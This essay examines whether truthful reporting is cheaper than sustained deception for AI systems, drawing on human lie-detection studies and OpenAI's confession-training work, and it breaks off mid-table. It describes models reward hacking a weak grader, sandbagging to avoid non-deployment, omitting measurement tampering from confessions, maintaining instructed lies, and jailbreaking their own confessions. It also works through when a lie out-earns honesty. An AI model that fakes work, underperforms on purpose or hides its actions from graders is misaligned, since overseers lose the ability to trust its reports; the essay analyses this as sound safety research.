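# The cost of keeping lies consistent, and whether truth stays cheaper for AI

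## What is claimed, and what lying costs people

According to the argument from consistency, lying takes more effort than telling the truth. A liar has to keep a lie consistent with everything else they say, with the records other people keep and with whatever happens next, whereas a true report agrees with all of these without any effort. The idea is far older than computers, but AI safety researchers have taken it up because they want AI systems to report truthfully on their own work and often cannot verify the reports. If telling the truth takes less effort, developers could hope for honest reports even from systems more capable than themselves. Sceptics reply that a very capable system can keep a false story consistent with almost no effort, and that hardly anyone checks.

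A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software for a user) might report that it ran all of a project's tests when it ran only half. That single false sentence is no harder to produce than the true one. But the user may ask how long the tests took or why the log file stops early, a colleague may ask the agent the same question tomorrow, and the code that the skipped tests cover may crash next month. If the agent keeps up its story, this is *sustained deception*, a false account that its author maintains over further questions, occasions or events. The *consistency cost* is the extra computation, and the extra risk of exposure, of keeping the account free of contradictions.

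The effort of keeping a lie consistent depends on the *checker*, the person or system that decides whether to accept the report, such as a human rater, a user, an auditor or another AI model. The *checking rate* is the share of reports that the checker tests beyond a first reading. The *contradiction rate* is the chance that one further question exposes a false account. A checker that could catch nearly every lie with one question catches none if it never asks. Much of the disagreement arises because one side looks at the contradiction rate and the other at the checking rate.

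### From the liar's memory to the web of facts

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, advised advocates that a speaker who adds an invention to his account of the facts must remember it for the whole case, because false things tend to be forgotten. He cited what was already a common saying, that a liar needs a good memory. The modern version, "If you tell the truth, you don't have to remember anything", is attributed to Mark Twain. Editors and quotation collectors usually trace it to an 1894 notebook entry published only after his death, which is better evidence than most Twain sayings have. Psychologists tend to repeat the line without checking it. For example, *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature* (Verschuere and in ´t Hout, 2016) opens with it and a similar line attributed to Abraham Lincoln, and gives no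 source for either.

Both sayings concern the mental effort of lying, whereas Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, attributes the difficulty to the way facts are connected. Facts are linked by cause and effect, so someone who lies about one fact may have to lie about related facts, and then about facts related to those. For example, a man invents a business trip, then confidential negotiations to explain why he can't discuss it, then an absent boss to stop his listener from telephoning. The liar also doesn't know which connections the listener knows. Yudkowsky repeatedly grants that many lies go undetected, but argues that people underestimate the risk because they can't see most of the connections that might expose them.

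Readers objected at once. One replied that blatant lies work perfectly on people, who rarely bother to sort them out. Another raised the case that matters most for AI: if a system falsely says that it has not acquired a dangerous goal, no other fact need contradict it until the system acts on the goal. Yudkowsky's own example also turned out to be flawed. He had imagined someone picking up a pebble from a driveway and telling a geologist that it came from a beach. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports that a geologist wrote in to say that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so an expert could not have told the difference.

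In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a method that asks a model for a second output after its main answer. This *confession* reports how well the model followed its instructions, and it earns reward only for its honesty. They expect models to learn to confess truthfully because the truth is easier to tell than an elaborate lie, and they call honesty the "path of least resistance".

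The claim can go further than any of these authors take it. An honest reporter needs one picture of the world and answers every question from it. A deceptive reporter needs that same picture to know what to hide, plus a false one and a way of deciding which to use. It must build the false picture without knowing what the checker will ask, which records the checker holds or what will happen later. A more able reporter can build a better false picture, but it still has to do the extra work. On this reasoning, telling the truth takes less work than lying at every level of ability, even if the difference becomes very small.

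### Three meanings of "cheaper"

That conclusion depends on what "cheaper" means. People in the debate shift between less computation per answer, higher expected reward, and being easier for training to find, and a behaviour can have one of these properties without the others.

Computation is the closest analogue of human effort. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and makes one pass through its network for each. A pass takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether the token belongs to a true sentence or a false one. Lying therefore takes more computation only if it takes more tokens, either in a longer answer or in the written reasoning (the *chain of thought*) that many models produce before they answer. Finding out the truth can also take more computation than lying. If a user asks whether the code works and the agent has not tested it, finding out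 may take an hour of computing, while answering "yes" takes a moment. "I have not tested it" is just as quick and is honest, but the user may like it less. The argument that lies take extra effort to keep consistent therefore applies only to information the system already has.

In training, a reward is the score that a grader gives to an output. A lie that takes no computation can still have a lower expected reward than an honest report if graders catch lies often enough and score honest reports well. Similar reasoning applies over longer periods. In the discussion of *Trust-maximizing AGI*, a forum post about a system built to maximise people's trust in it, one contributor argues that honesty is the better long-run strategy if the system gives enough weight to future trust, and that a system focused on short-term trust lacks this reason to be honest.

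Training strengthens behaviour that the model happens to try and that scores well, so a lie could be the highest-scoring policy available and still never emerge, because the model never tries a good enough version of it. A model may also learn a crude lie early, before it can do the honest work. Barak and colleagues define their "path of least resistance" as the easiest way to maximise the expected reward for confessing, which combines ease and reward.

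One of their experiments bears on training. They gave a model writing tasks in which each sentence had to have a certain number of words, and they used a weaker model, which counted badly, to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool this grader on the main task, for instance by writing "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the failures. Yet the confessions, graded by the same weaker model, became more accurate in the cases where the answers fooled it, and ended near 100% accuracy. So training can produce honest confessions even when the model is fooling the same grader on the main task. This was an easy case, though, because even a weak grader can see that the count is off once a confession points to the sentence, and the model never had to defend a false confession against a follow-up question.

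### What laboratories have measured in people

Research on human liars concerns effort, the human counterpart of computation. In a typical experiment, people use a keyboard to answer simple questions as fast as possible, truthfully on some trials and falsely on others. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues that pooled 114 such studies with 3,307 participants. People took longer to lie than to tell the truth, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.05. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

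Verschuere and in ´t Hout ran a test of this kind on violent male offenders in three Dutch forensic institutions, partly to find out whether people with psychopathic traits lie without effort. Each man saw a cue to lie, tell the truth or choose for himself, and then a question, such as whether the year was 2014. He started with €5 and lost 5 cents for an error and 20 cents for a slow answer. The 50 men analysed made errors on 32% of trials when they had to lie and 18% when they had to tell the truth. Correct answers took 1,525 milliseconds for lies and 1,422 for truths. Psychopathic traits were not robustly related to either difference. When the men could choose, they lied on 22% of trials, though the fines for slow and wrong answers may explain that as well as a preference for the truth would.

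Someone who tries to lie on a yes-or-no question and fails gives the true answer. The errors in this experiment are therefore mostly cases where the man told the truth without meaning to, or his finger slipped. That makes them more interesting to a checker than a difference of a tenth of a second.

The 103-millisecond difference is also less useful than its effect size suggests. Verschuere and in ´t Hout report an effect size of 0.79, which they calculate by dividing by the spread of the within-person differences. Dividing by the ordinary spread between people gives about 0.39. The difference is therefore much less useful to a checker who doesn't already know how fast a person answers when honest.

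In conversation, the signs of lying nearly disappear. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarises a meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt of 41 studies and nine speech cues, including speech rate, pauses and slips. Only higher pitch (effect size 0.268) and slower responses (0.177) were reliably linked to lying. If response times are normally distributed, an effect of 0.177 means that a randomly chosen lie is slower than a randomly chosen truth about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

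Interviewers have tried to widen the gap between lies and truths by making the task harder for everyone, on the theory that liars have less mental capacity to spare. Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, tested this by having students answer general-knowledge statements truthfully or falsely while holding a growing list of words in memory. The difference between lies and truths, which they had predicted would grow with the load, held up at lower loads and disappeared at the highest. The load impaired truth-telling more than lying, so making the task harder may mostly damage honest answers.

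The standard criticism of this literature is that an experimenter orders the lies, each lasts one key press, and at worst they cost a few euros. Verschuere and in ´t Hout add that most participants told more truths than lies over the session, and frequent truth-telling by itself makes lying harder. Geven and colleagues tried to avoid ordering the lies by giving students a trivia quiz with a bonus for a perfect score and two questions that almost nobody could answer without looking them up. Of the 237 students they could classify as cheats or fair players, 175 cheated of their own accord. In a later test, these students were slower on the items they had looked up, as were students who had been told to cheat. But the researchers told everyone in that test to deny knowing the answers, so even the students who had chosen to cheat were lying under instruction.

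The argument from consistency faces a bigger gap than any of these, because nobody in these timed tests has to keep a story going. After each keypress, the next question is about something else. The large effect sizes therefore measure the added effort of making one false statement and provide almost no evidence about the effort of sustained deception. That effort might be much higher, since a liar has more and more earlier statements to stay consistent with. It might also be lower than one would guess, because people outside laboratories can choose lies they are able to keep up.

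### Practice and preparation

When Yudkowsky quoted Walter Scott on the tangled web of deceit, one reader replied with a couplet saying that people who practise get quite good at it. Experiments partly support this. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Hu and colleagues that tested people twice and varied what they did in between. One group heard how it had done and was encouraged to speed up, and lying became less of a burden for that group. Another group got the same encouragement and 360 extra trials of lying, and its difference between lies and truths disappeared. In *When deception becomes easy*, people took an average of 1,577 milliseconds to lie and 1,410 to tell the truth. The size of the gap depended on how often a group had to lie, except on trials with a cue, where it was the same for all groups.

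By contrast, *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials* reports that lies were slower and more error-prone throughout an experiment, with no systematic change as people gained experience. In three experiments by Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005), in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, the delay stayed constant whether or not people were prepared to deceive. Mazzuca and colleagues call the findings on practice disputed and note that "practice" means quite different things in different studies. The difference between lying and telling the truth disappeared when people drilled their lies to get faster, which is probably not the same as sitting through many trials.

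*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) explains why rehearsal should make lying easier. A prepared liar only has to remember to lie and recall an answer, adjusting it a little to the situation, which takes less effort than deciding to lie and constructing an answer. But rehearsal covers only the questions the liar thought of, and Mazzuca and colleagues cite work in which unexpected questions burdened liars more than truth-tellers. For a language model, the nearest thing to rehearsal is training, which can run to far more than 360 trials. If graders keep rewarding a certain false account, the model gets practice at giving it without anyone intending it.

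### Where the cost comes from, and whether a language model pays it

Theories of deception break the human effort into parts, and the parts do not all carry over to machines.

Liars have to hold back the truth because, on the account that Walczyk and colleagues favour, hearing a question automatically brings the true answer to mind. Keeping a secret may make this worse, because trying not to think of something tends to bring it back. It is hard to say whether anything similar happens in a language model, and the difficulty starts with the definition of a lie. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals, and they regard getting clear examples of such deception as the main bottleneck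 for research on detecting it. A model that repeats a common error that it believes has no truth to hold back. If a model does have one, any conflict would show up as slips, if at all, and not as a delay before the next word, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token. Slips were also the larger of the two effects in the offenders.

Liars have to invent a story that is plausible, doesn't contradict itself and fits what the listener knows, and they often save effort by slightly altering a true memory. Inventing is plainly easier for language models, which produce fluent, specific detail by default and have absorbed more about pebbles, test suites and business trips than any one liar. One participant in the forum discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* describes models making up support for whatever they said earlier, then agreeing when challenged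 that they were wrong and making up something new. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, these models can invent detail with very little effort but fail to defend it consistently. They also can't work out from general knowledge what is in the user's log file.

People who lie have to seem sincere, so they watch the listener for suspicion and control their own voice and manner. A model that communicates in text has no voice or face to control. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, so models tend to sound assured and helpful whether the content is true or false. A lying model still has to infer the checker's suspicion from the questions and plan around it. A person does this silently, but a model that has to work it out in its chain of thought leaves a written plan that a monitor may read. Barak and colleagues warn, however, that future designs could make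 such reasoning less legible.

People who lie also have to remember what they said, as Quintilian pointed out. A language model hardly has this problem within a single conversation. Its *context window*, the text it can draw on while writing the next token, includes the user's messages and its own earlier answers, word for word. In current systems the window can hold a book. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can also use the same mechanism to access the internal processing behind its original answer, including what it never put into words. However, very long conversations overflow the window, models can overlook material in the middle of a long text, and some software deletes the chain of thought between turns, so the model still has its false statement but not the plan behind it. Even so, no human liar has anything close to this transcript. Whoever checks the model's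 statements usually has the visible part of it too.

Between conversations, a lie becomes harder to keep consistent. Talking to a model does not change its weights, the numbers set in training, so a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one unless the surrounding software has saved notes and loads them. When the colleague asks about the tests tomorrow, the coding agent has no record of having claimed that they all ran. To answer honestly, it can reopen the log, but it has nowhere to look up yesterday's lie. Economists have modelled the same situation with human liars who forget what they said. A checker can exploit this forgetting by *resampling*, which means asking the model the same question in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answer. How much this catches depends on the kind of lie. An agent that habitually reports that every test passed will say so again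 without remembering anything, but the running time it made up to go with the claim will probably change.

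## Writing down when honesty pays better

Suppose the coding agent has run half of the tests and must report on them. It can admit this or claim to have run them all. Which report leaves the agent better off depends on how likely the checker is to accept each one, the reward for acceptance, the penalty if the checker catches a lie, and how much computing each report takes.

### The comparison

Let *a* be the chance that the checker accepts an honest report, and *f* the chance that a false one passes. An accepted report earns a reward *R*, whether or not it is true. A false report that the checker catches incurs a penalty *P*. An honest report that the checker wrongly rejects earns nothing but incurs no penalty. Producing the truthful report takes computing worth *T*, and producing the lie takes computing worth *L*, both measured in the same units as the reward. The average earnings are then:

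- honest report: *aR* − *T*
- false report: *fR* − (1 − *f*)*P* − *L*

Honesty pays better when

(1 − *f*)*P* + (*L* − *T*) > (*f* − *a*)*R*

The left side is the expected penalty for lying plus the extra computing that the lie takes. The right side is what a liar gains if false reports are accepted more often than honest ones. If both reports take equal computing and there is no penalty, the condition reduces to *a* > *f*, meaning that honesty is the better choice when the checker accepts honest reports more often than false ones.

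In training, the computing terms drop out unless the developers penalize long answers, because a grader scores the text and not the computation used to produce it. Even then, the penalty can favor lying, since a flat denial can be shorter than an admission with evidence. The argument from consistency therefore depends mostly on *f*, which falls only if somebody checks. If a checker tests one report in 100, and a test exposes one lie in ten, a lie still passes 99.9% of the time.

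### Faking the work and admitting it

Barak and colleagues base their claim about the "path of least resistance" on this kind of comparison. They imagine a hard programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests, and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that doesn't do the job. Researchers call the second approach *reward hacking*, or getting a high score through a loophole. If success by either route earns a reward *R*, the real attempt earns 0.1*R* on average and the hack earns 0.5*R*, so training favours the hack.

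The model then writes a confession, which earns a separate reward. Suppose the confession grader also accepts a false denial half the time. With no penalty and equal computing, honesty earns more reward once the grader verifies honest confessions more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect it to do much better. A model that cheated on purpose can show how it cheated, and a grader can confirm one specified fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. More blatant cheating should also be easier to prove.

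The table shows the total rewards, in multiples of *R*, assuming the grader accepts 90% of honest confessions. The 90% is only an illustration.

| What the model does | Reward for the work | Reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a real attempt and reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fakes the work and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fakes the work and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

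An AI may therefore find it easier to tell the truth in its report even when faking the work is easier than doing it. A developer who sees confessions become more honest can't conclude that the work is becoming more honest too. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

This result depends on rewarding the confession separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that, in training, the confession's score never affects the main answer's score, so the model is not penalised for an admission. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn itself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the offence.

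Ordinary users don't give a separate reward for honest confessions. If the coding agent admits that it skipped half the tests, the user will probably reject the work. If there is no separate reward and an admission forfeits the reward for the work, faking and admitting it earns nothing, a real attempt earns 0.1*R*, and faking and denying it can earn up to 0.5*R*. Lying becomes the best policy, even though it is no easier than before. Models may therefore confess honestly as much because of how developers reward confessions as because lying is difficult.

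Using the same 50% for the hack and the denial is also a problem, because a grader's mistakes may be consistent. A hack that fooled the grader once would then fool it again when the model denies hacking, so denials would nearly always pass after a hack that worked and almost never after one that failed. The average is still 50%, but a model that could tell whether its hack had worked would do best to deny hacking if it had and admit it if it hadn't.

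One of the OpenAI authors answered a similar objection on the forum LessWrong. He accepted that a model that could perfectly predict what it could get away with might learn to say exactly that. He argued that a model with less than perfect foresight would be safer admitting what it did, because it can supply evidence and the grader is very unlikely to disbelieve it. But a model can gain from lying without perfect foresight. If graders accept 90% of admissions and there is no penalty for lying, a model gains by lying whenever its denial has more than a 90% chance of passing.

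### What confession training has achieved

After the model gives its main answer, the developer asks it for a confession that lists everything the answer should have done, including instructions the user only implied, and analyses whether the answer did each one. The confession also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate model grades it for completeness and accuracy without having the correct answer to the original task. Developers can therefore add confessions to almost any training task, including those where nobody can be sure whether the model followed its instructions.

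OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way, then tested it on tasks that differed from those in training and were meant to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, invented facts and scheming. Averaged across these tests, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. On that definition, the figure is a share of all answers, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had broken an instruction in half of its answers, and 22% if it had done so in a fifth of them.

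Confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought before its main answer, which suggests that the model was not just copying an admission from its written reasoning.

The word-count experiment comes closest to directly testing the 10% and 50% example. In it, confessions became nearly 100% accurate while the model fooled the grader on the main task. Wu, one of the OpenAI authors, writes on LessWrong that the weak grader detected about half of the wrong counts at the start of training. OpenAI also had a stronger model check the answers, and found that true accuracy on the task fell while the weak grader's scores rose.

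Admissions were so easy to confirm in this experiment that *a* was close to 1, and a denial would have had to pass almost every time to do as well. The experiment therefore supports the claim for faults that are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but most of the dispute is about faults that are harder to confirm.

The experiment also lacks a control. Wu acknowledges that the team did not train a model on the same task without the confession reward, although he expects that its confessions would have been much less accurate. A critic at Anthropic thought it somewhat more likely that confessions would improve anyway, because learning to cheat may also make a model better at recognising cheating. He based this on unpublished experiments with a model that learned to cheat at coding. Without the control, nobody can tell how much of the rise to 100% came from rewarding honesty.

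In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its earlier confessions already reported good behaviour or didn't mention the issue. After misbehaviour, the trained model's confessions more often reported that it had failed to follow an instruction because of the misbehaviour, and less often expressed uncertainty about whether the misbehaviour had happened.

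One test, for *sandbagging* (doing badly on purpose), seemed to show the opposite. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers to stay below the limit. After training, more of its confessions fell short of a full admission. In most of these cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say why. One author agreed in the LessWrong discussion that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. In terms of payoffs, a possible reason is that a grader can confirm that answers are wrong but has little way to confirm a motive, so a model may lose nothing by leaving the motive out.

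### When an admission is hard to follow

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, raised the same worry about *measurement tampering*, in which a model interferes with the signals that people use to judge its work. A confession could accurately list a few small faults but omit the tampering, and a grader that hasn't noticed the tampering would still score it as complete. If the model does describe the tampering, the grader may misunderstand a complicated explanation and mark it as inaccurate. Roger supposed a 0.1% chance that the grader notices the tampering and a 5% chance that it misunderstands an honest explanation. He concluded that, with those numbers, the model's best policy is to leave the tampering out.

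This kind of deception takes almost no effort to keep up. The confession contains no false statement about the tampering, so the model has nothing to keep consistent until someone asks about it directly.

Roger's percentages are hypothetical, but they show how large a penalty would have to be. Honest admissions pass 95% of the time, so *a* = 0.95, and omissions pass 99.9% of the time, so *f* = 0.999. With equal computing, honesty pays when

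0.95*R* > 0.999*R* − 0.001*P*

which means that *P* must be more than 49 times *R*. In general, the break-even penalty, counted in rewards, is the chance of misunderstanding an admission divided by the chance of catching an omission, minus one. The next table keeps the chance of misunderstanding at 5%.

| Chance that the grader notices the tampering | Penalty at which honesty breaks even |
|---|---|
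| 0.1% | 49 times the reward |
| 0.5% | 9 times |
| 1% | 4 times |
| 2.5% | equal to the reward |
| 5% | no penalty needed |

The OpenAI team's reply addresses both columns of the table. One team member said that they were exploring ways to strengthen the grader, for example by giving it more compute than the model it grades, and that they were shaping the reward so that leaving out any tampering or judgement call carries a heavy penalty. Strengthening the grader helps a great deal when detection is rare. Raising detection from 0.1% to 1% cuts the necessary penalty from 49 rewards to 4. A stronger grader may also reduce misunderstandings. But a human simulator, which reports what a human would conclude from the visible evidence, could have a lower chance of detection than any in the table.

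A very large penalty is also ineffective in training if it rarely applies. If the grader notices one omission in 1,000, a training run with 1,000 omissions has a 37% chance of penalising none of them. In that case, training would only reward omissions.

The penalty must also not fall on honest models. The figure of 49 assumes that a misunderstood admission earns nothing and is never mistaken for a cover-up. Suppose instead that the grader treats one misunderstood admission in 50 as a cover-up. One-fiftieth of 5% is 0.1%, so honest models incur the penalty as often as models that keep quiet. No penalty, however large, can then make honesty the better-rewarded choice. Above that rate of mistakes, raising the penalty makes honesty less attractive.

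Roger suggested a bonus instead, which would grow with the seriousness of the worst thing that the model accurately confesses. If an accepted admission earns a bonus *B* on top of the usual reward, honesty pays when

0.95(*R* + *B*) > 0.999*R*

which requires *B* to be only a little more than 5% of *R*. The bonus can be so much smaller than the penalty because an honest model collects it 95% of the time, whereas a silent model pays the penalty 0.1% of the time.

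The bonus needed grows quickly as admissions become harder to understand. Roger thought the approach would probably work where the grader has at least a 20% chance of understanding the explanation. At 20%, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large gives a model that did nothing wrong a reason to invent a serious fault, since the model would gain if the invention fooled the grader more than about one time in five. With a 5% bonus, it would have to fool the grader about 95% of the time.

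Another participant proposed that developers plant training tasks with subtle ways to cheat that they already know about. The grader would be told what an honest confession has to contain, so it could catch omissions and correctly interpret admissions it would otherwise misread. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes on these planted tasks, Roger's numbers hold on all the others, and the model can't tell which tasks are planted. Honesty then earns more reward than lying, without any penalty or bonus, once planted tasks make up about 4.7% of the total.

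A reply in the same thread warned that a competent schemer might recognise the planted tasks and confess only there. OpenAI has so far added confessions to its ordinary training tasks without planting any cheats. Barak and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model doesn't learn to confess only in settings that look like safety tests. Without planted cheats, though, the grader has no special knowledge to draw on when the cheating is subtle.

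### Whether the model had any reason to lie

The critic at Anthropic had a more basic objection to OpenAI's results. The tests tempted the model to misbehave, but it wasn't clear that the model had any incentive to lie about this afterwards. One of the OpenAI authors agreed that the team had chosen the tests to provoke bad behaviour in the main answer, not dishonest confessions. He also agreed that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well without any special training.

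The team then checked the untrained model's faulty confessions and found no deliberate omissions. After training, too, OpenAI attributed almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. The 4.4% therefore mainly measures how well the model recognises its own failures. It gives little information about *f*, because a team can't measure how often lies pass if the model hardly ever lies.

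The critic's best guess was that training had made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. Wu thought this might be true, but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest. He pointed out that the tests used a different grader from the one used in training, and that it checked whether the confession admitted a specific kind of misbehaviour. This is a good reason to think that the model had not simply learned what the training grader rewarded. But he had also noticed that the training grader tended to give higher scores to longer confessions. A longer confession contains more sentences that a test grader could read as an admission, and on some tests the model did confess slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

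For models that do lie, the better evidence comes from Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the critic's own group. They trained models to report honestly on themselves, then tested them in five settings unlike the training, three of which used models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. On average, honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. Training for honesty can therefore carry over to new lies, but nearly half of the answers were still not honest.

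Wang and colleagues also tried reserving part of the output for honest statements, an idea close to confession. Training the model to use this format worked no better than training it to be honest in general and then asking for an honest answer in that format. The critic concluded that honesty training helps only on questions where the model would otherwise have lied. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it already says so. He remained optimistic that a separate honest output could work, and the OpenAI author thought the confession results were some evidence that it does.

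A small outside reproduction, using a model with about 8 billion weights, did put pressure on the confessions themselves by giving the model instructions that pushed it away from honesty. The confessions stayed honest under most of these instructions, but not under an explicit *jailbreak*, a prompt written to override the model's training. However, an instruction to lie differs from a reward for lying, and only the reward enters the payoff comparison.

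All these sums assume the model acts as if the rewards will count. Roger pointed out that a model may sometimes be more than 99.9999% sure that it is not in training. He was thinking of rare and dangerous acts that may never come up in training, such as trying to copy itself out of the developer's computers. When deciding what to report, such a model would discount a penalty of 49 rewards by a factor of a million, so its choice would depend on what it hoped to gain from the act itself.

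In response, the OpenAI author suggests that training could make honest confession a reflex, just as developers could train a model always to write an exclamation mark after the word "apple". A model with such a reflex would confess honestly even when it expected to gain by lying. He added that a model aware of the reflex might try to jailbreak itself by writing something into its own context that would make its later confession inaccurate. Researchers don't yet know how to prevent that, he said, but he would consider it significant progress if models had to go to such lengths to cheat.

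## Follow-up questions within one conversation

The simplest way to test a report is to ask another question in the same conversation. *Cross-examination* means choosing further questions so that a false account is likely to contradict itself or known facts. The coding agent that skipped half its tests can reread everything it has said, so the checker can't rely on it forgetting and needs questions that are hard for a liar to answer even with a perfect transcript.

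### Hiding what the questions are for

In *Complex Questionnaires*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) worked out how a checker should choose yes-or-no questions when it can't verify the answers. The checker wants to accept only people with certain characteristics, which make up their *profile*. Honest people answer truthfully, while liars ignore their own profile and try to give a set of answers that the checker will accept.

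The liar doesn't know which answer sheets pass, but it notices patterns among those that do. Its *rank*, *d*, measures how complicated these patterns can be. A rank-0 liar notices only when everyone who passed gave the same answer to a question. A liar of rank *d* also notices when everyone who passed and gave certain answers to up to *d* questions gave the same answer to another question. The liar then picks at random among the answer sheets that fit every pattern it has noticed. Its chance of passing is the number of sheets that pass divided by the number it picks from.

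In their example, a checker wants scholars who are interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. Suppose it asks about each field directly. Four of the eight possible answer sheets are acceptable: the one with three yeses and the three with exactly two. No single answer is required, so a rank-0 liar notices nothing and passes half the time. A rank-1 liar notices that people who said no to one field always said yes to the other two. Only the four acceptable sheets follow that rule, so this liar always passes.

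Suppose the checker instead asks whether the scholar is familiar with three books. *Sex and Reason* is by a leading figure in law and economics, *The Book Club Murder* is by a scholar of law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?* is by an economic historian. In the example, scholars know a book only if they are interested in both of its fields. Someone with two of the interests knows one book, and someone with all three knows every book, so the acceptable sheets have one yes or three. Knowing one answer no longer helps a liar predict another, and a rank-1 liar passes only half the time. A rank-2 liar always passes, because it can work out the third answer from the other two.

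The checker can do better by adding four questions, each of which would get a yes from only one of the four acceptable kinds of scholar. A yes to any of these determines every other answer. But a rank-1 liar sees nothing wrong with answering no to all four and then giving any combination of answers about the books, which adds eight sheets, all of them wrong. It picks from 12 sheets, of which four are right, so its chance of passing is one in three. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire can lower that chance further when there are four acceptable profiles.

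| Liar's rank | Three questions about fields | Three questions about books | Books plus four more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes 1/2 of the time | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| 1 | always | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | always | always | always |

### What more questions can achieve

With the best possible questionnaire, a liar's chance of passing depends only on the liar's rank and on how many profiles the checker would accept. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that this chance falls towards zero very quickly for a liar of any fixed rank as the number of acceptable profiles grows.

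In the proof, the checker chooses questions that are as independent of one another as possible, so that for any *d* + 1 of them, every combination of answers appears in some acceptable profile. A liar of rank *d* then finds no rules and has to guess. With 1,000 acceptable profiles and 30 such questions, at most 1,000 of roughly a billion answer sheets pass, so the liar has about one chance in a million.

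This suggests asking questions that honest reporters would answer in many different ways. "Did all the tests run?" has only one acceptable answer, which any liar can give. Questions about the tests' running times, warnings and order have answers that vary from project to project and depend on one another.

With *m* questions, a liar of rank *m* − 1 always passes, because it can tell from any *m* − 1 answers whether they rule out a yes or a no to the remaining question. Adding questions raises the rank that a liar needs, but only up to a point. If there are *n* acceptable profiles, a liar of rank *n* − 1 passes every questionnaire, however long. A badly chosen question can even help the liar. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a fourth question raises a rank-1 liar's chance of passing from 3/4 to 4/5, because it splits one acceptable answer sheet into two without adding any new way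 to go wrong.

A language model can reread the whole conversation, so its design allows it to use a rule that links the last answer to every earlier one, but it may not be capable enough to find the rule.

### A liar that can work backwards

These results depend on the strong assumption that the liar sees patterns in the answers but can't infer what kind of person would give them. Glazer and Rubinstein admit that a liar who could do this would probably work out what kind of person the checker wants and answer as that person would, in which case no questionnaire would stop it.

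A capable language model can easily do this. It can probably name the author of *Sex and Reason* and describe his work. It can guess from the three titles that the checker is looking for scholars who work across disciplines, invent an economic historian, and answer yes to one book and no to the other two. It passes without having seen an accepted answer sheet, so its rank doesn't matter.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a standard personality test as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy from as few as five of its questions. GPT-4's answers moved further towards what people find desirable as the researchers put more questions in one prompt. An extra question can therefore help a model by giving it more information about what the checker wants to hear.

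The format of the questions can make models' answers less self-flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that nine models gave strongly flattering answers on rating scales, but much less flattering ones when they had to choose between equally desirable statements. Even if a checker can't hide what a questionnaire is about, it may be able to hide which answer it prefers.

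A checker who knows some of the facts is also in a stronger position than the checker in the economists' model, who can't verify anything. If the user has the log, the coding agent has to give the actual running times, not just plausible ones. It could run the missing tests to find out, but then the tests would have been done. Questions the model can answer from general knowledge test only whether it can tell a plausible story.

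### How long instructed lies last

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models keep up a lie when asked a follow-up question. The researchers gave five models 600 trivia, translation and maths questions and told them to mislead the user, keep track of their false claims and stay consistent. This instruction appeared either in the *system prompt*, which a chatbot's operator writes before the conversation begins, or in the user's first message. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the same model answered correctly without the instruction.

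After each lie, the model did an unrelated task and then answered one follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up reworded the original question. For maths and translation, it built on the false answer. For instance, a model that had claimed 314 plus 527 is 731 might have to say that 731 minus 527 is 314 to stay consistent.

The published consistency rates, such as 88% for GPT-4o, exclude every case where the model stopped lying. The last column shows the share of first lies that the model both kept up and kept consistent, which is the figure a checker needs.

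| Model and place of the instruction | First lies | Lied again | Lied again consistently | Share of first lies that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 | 198 | 173 | 71% |
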